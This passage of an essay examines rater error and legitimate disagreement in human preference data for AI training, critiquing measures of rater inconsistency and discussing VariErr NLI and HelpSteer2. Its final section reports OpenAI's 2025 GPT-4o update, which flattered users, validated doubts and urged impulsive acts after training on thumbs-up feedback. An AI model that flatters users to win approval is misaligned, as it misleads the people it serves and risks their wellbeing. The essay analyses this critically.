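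Removing a random half of the raters would also have changed some verdicts, but the appendix doesn't include a count. The number could be considerable, because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases and aimed to take almost two thirds of their prompts from the middle of their harm scale.

A more serious problem is what the paper counts as inconsistency here. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not use repeated answers. Instead, they had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

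inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, since the theme then makes no difference to how much her scores vary. But a careful rater could also produce that ratio. Suppose two people each rate five prompts about self-harm and five about privacy:

| | Scores for self-harm | Scores for privacy | Inconsistency |
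|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 |
| Second rater | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | about 1.1 |

By this measure, the first rater, who goes entirely by theme, is perfectly consistent, while the second appears to have no preferences. But the second may have read every prompt closely and distinguished a question about how to help a friend from a request for a method. Li and colleagues included prompts at every level of harm, so a rater had good reason to give different scores within a theme.

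This might also explain why the more consistent raters were harsher (across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings push the results towards permissiveness. That is possible, but a rater who gives a high score to anything on an alarming topic will also look harsher and more consistent than one who makes exceptions for the milder prompts. Filtering out inconsistent raters could then remove the people who read most carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

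Even with a better measure, inconsistency alone would not justify removing a rater. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and one person gives it 95% of the time and another 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the best way to combine their answers is to weight each person's answer by the natural logarithm of their odds of being right, which is 2.94 for the first and 0.85 for the second. The second person's answer should therefore count 29% as much as the first's, and removing it would lose useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest weighting as a gentler alternative to removal. But if the raters have different tastes, giving less weight to inconsistent people gives consistent people more say over what everyone reads.

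It is also hard to tell which raters are inconsistent. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each person's items be repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. On a choice between two replies, someone who gives their usual answer 70% of the time will repeat their earlier answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for someone who answers at random. Over 20 repeats, that is an average difference of fewer than two answers. Repeats are cheap enough to be worth including, but they are better for finding questions that many people answer inconsistently than for dismissing individual raters.

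### Labels that their own authors rejected

Letting raters identify their own errors may be better. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, a task in which people read a text and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or neither. They took 500 items from a collection in which people had already disagreed about the labels.

Four annotators (Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the authors) chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a sentence explaining each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who wrote it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it to an item rejected their own explanation for it.

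By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels, or 14.7%, were errors. The paper also says that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. This number is higher than 129, presumably because it includes every item for which at least one annotator rejected their own explanation. Some disagreement remained after the errors were removed, as the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each.

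Some of the errors were slips. One text says that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people. An annotator read the statement that the Jesuits had helped to convert people there and marked it as true. Her explanation was "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with the text. All four annotators, including her, later rejected her answer.

In another, less clear item, a text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement false because the text mentions cents, not dollars. She later rejected her explanation, perhaps because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one, so her label counts as an error. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so her label would have counted as valid if those three had decided by majority.

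This kind of rejection is fairly good evidence of a mistake, because the annotators had a month to forget what they had written and nobody had to defend an answer in front of colleagues. But they also saw everyone else's explanations, so some may have been persuaded, as Savage may have been by his table, rather than reminded of what they already thought. They also judged whether an explanation made sense, not whether they would still choose the label, and a person can give a poor reason for a label she still thinks is right.

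Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various methods found the errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. *Average precision* is roughly the share of real errors near the top of a list, averaged over the positions where errors appear.

| How the method ranked the labels | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7% | 15 |
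| GPT-3.5's opinion of the explanations | 17.6% | 21 |
| Metadata Archaeology, which looks for labels that a network learns in the same way as known errors | 17.7% | 18 |
| Datamaps, which looks for labels that a network is slow to learn | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4's opinion of the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 online workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
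| The other annotators' opinions of the explanations | 46.5% | 47 |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by Datamaps | 50.4% | not reported |

Counting annotators works well partly because the paper treats a label as an error only if everyone who chose it rejected their own explanation for it. Annotators rejected about one in nine of their own explanations. If they had done so at random, a label chosen by one person would have been an error 11% of the time, and a label chosen by two people about 1% of the time. Less popular labels would therefore have had a higher error rate even if popularity had nothing to do with being right.

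The false alarms matter more for anyone who plans to delete suspicious labels. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious, 54 were valid, and at least 43 of those came from ambiguous items with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would have removed a third of the errors, but also the 54 valid labels. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better, but none of these methods was good at separating mistakes from unusual opinions.

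Later research has added detail without removing this difficulty. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds of VariErr to estimate how hard each item is and how annotators consistently differ. This is useful because a strict annotator, who rejects many of her own explanations, will appear to make more errors than a lenient one. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. People disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. This count excludes mistakes that all the raters share, because they don't show up as disagreement.

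### Keeping the disagreement

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, think the right way to handle disagreement between raters depends on the task. If people count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means that somebody miscounted. If they decide whether a sentence is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and researchers should record the disagreement. Tasks such as describing an unclear picture fall in between. Even in the most subjective tasks some answers are mistakes, so Kraus and Kroll reject treating every answer as equally valid. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to prevent mistakes.

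They also repeat a warning about aiming too hard for agreement. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that their raters agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters made few mistakes in applying the rules, but hardly any viewer would have agreed with the result.

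Li and colleagues collected the PluriHarms ratings because they regard disagreement about harm as informative. The ratings offer modest support for this view. Traits such as education, politics and experience of abuse online explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Models that adapted to individual raters also predicted their ratings better. So some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, although these could include lasting biases, which would also improve predictions. Because each person rated each prompt only once, it is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement would have changed if people had rated the prompts again.

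Xu and colleagues distinguish errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking on the wrong label, from *human label variation*, which is legitimate disagreement. Researchers used to discard this variation as noise, and later used it to make models more accurate. Xu and colleagues argue that it is worth preserving as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the diversity of human values. They acknowledge that it is still hard to separate from error in practice.

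The original version of HelpSteer2 gave only the average of several raters' scores, so five scores of 3 would have looked the same as two 1s, a 3 and two 5s. A later version includes the individual scores, and Xu and colleagues want other datasets to include them too. Publishing every answer takes little work and lets researchers who disagree about what counts as an error each apply their own rule.

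Disagreement among raters is a weaker reason to vary a model's replies when some of it may come from mistakes. If three of ten raters chose reply B by mistake, a model that gives reply B three times in ten is giving a reply that none of them preferred. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the same problem with methods for representing diverse preferences, which assume that the people in question have preferences. A model still has to say something when people disagree. For such cases, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding judgment and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

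Conitzer and colleagues ask how people's expressed judgements relate to their actual preferences. A company that "corrects" three Bs to As before training assumes that the three people made mistakes, and nobody who receives only the corrected data can check that assumption. If they really preferred B, the correction has removed the only evidence of their preference from the data. The company could keep the original answers and record its corrections separately, with the reason for each.

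It could also ask questions that force fewer doubtful answers. Conitzer and colleagues discuss formats including ranking only some of the replies, giving an imprecise score such as "between 7 and 9", and explaining a preference in ordinary words. These would let a rater who can't tell two replies apart say so instead of inventing a preference. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that on controversial questions a model could vary its replies, or combine a few that together represent what people want, instead of always giving the most popular one.

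### The GPT-4o update

Ratings can also train a model to behave badly even when people agree with each other and answer consistently. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

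Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released it. It later called this "the wrong call" and now says it will block a release over such doubts even if users' ratings are good.

A small preference among users can become a constant behavior in a model. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 55% of flattering replies and 50% of candid ones. Only one user in twenty may care about the difference, but a model rewarded for thumbs-up will get more reward by flattering everyone.

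OpenAI judged the result wrong because its Model Spec, a published guide to how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and because the new behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

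These reasons don't all imply that users were mistaken about what they preferred. The Model Spec is the company's standard, and a company may reasonably refuse to provide flattery to people who want it. The concern about mental health, like the dietitian's about the patient's heart, could justify overruling users even if they had reported their preferences accurately. Only the appeal to long-term satisfaction compares what users said at first with what the same users would say later. Even that comparison could mislead, since a person who has enjoyed a year of flattery may be very satisfied with it.

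Many of the thumbs-up ratings were probably correct answers to a narrow question. A man who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant can sincerely approve of the reply without wanting an adviser who calls every plan brilliant. He rated one reply, but training used his rating to shape the kind of adviser he would get. Nesov had the same worry about interviewers' questions.

None of the methods for finding unreliable raters would have helped here. Users who enjoy praise do so consistently, and if most users enjoy it, there is little disagreement to investigate. OpenAI could have shown some users their flattering replies again a few days later, next to candid ones, and asked which kind they wanted from then on. If most had chosen the candid replies, that would have been evidence that their first ratings did not reflect what they wanted from ChatGPT. If most had chosen flattery again,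 OpenAI could still have withdrawn the update because it was harmful or dishonest, but it could hardly have claimed that users preferred something else.
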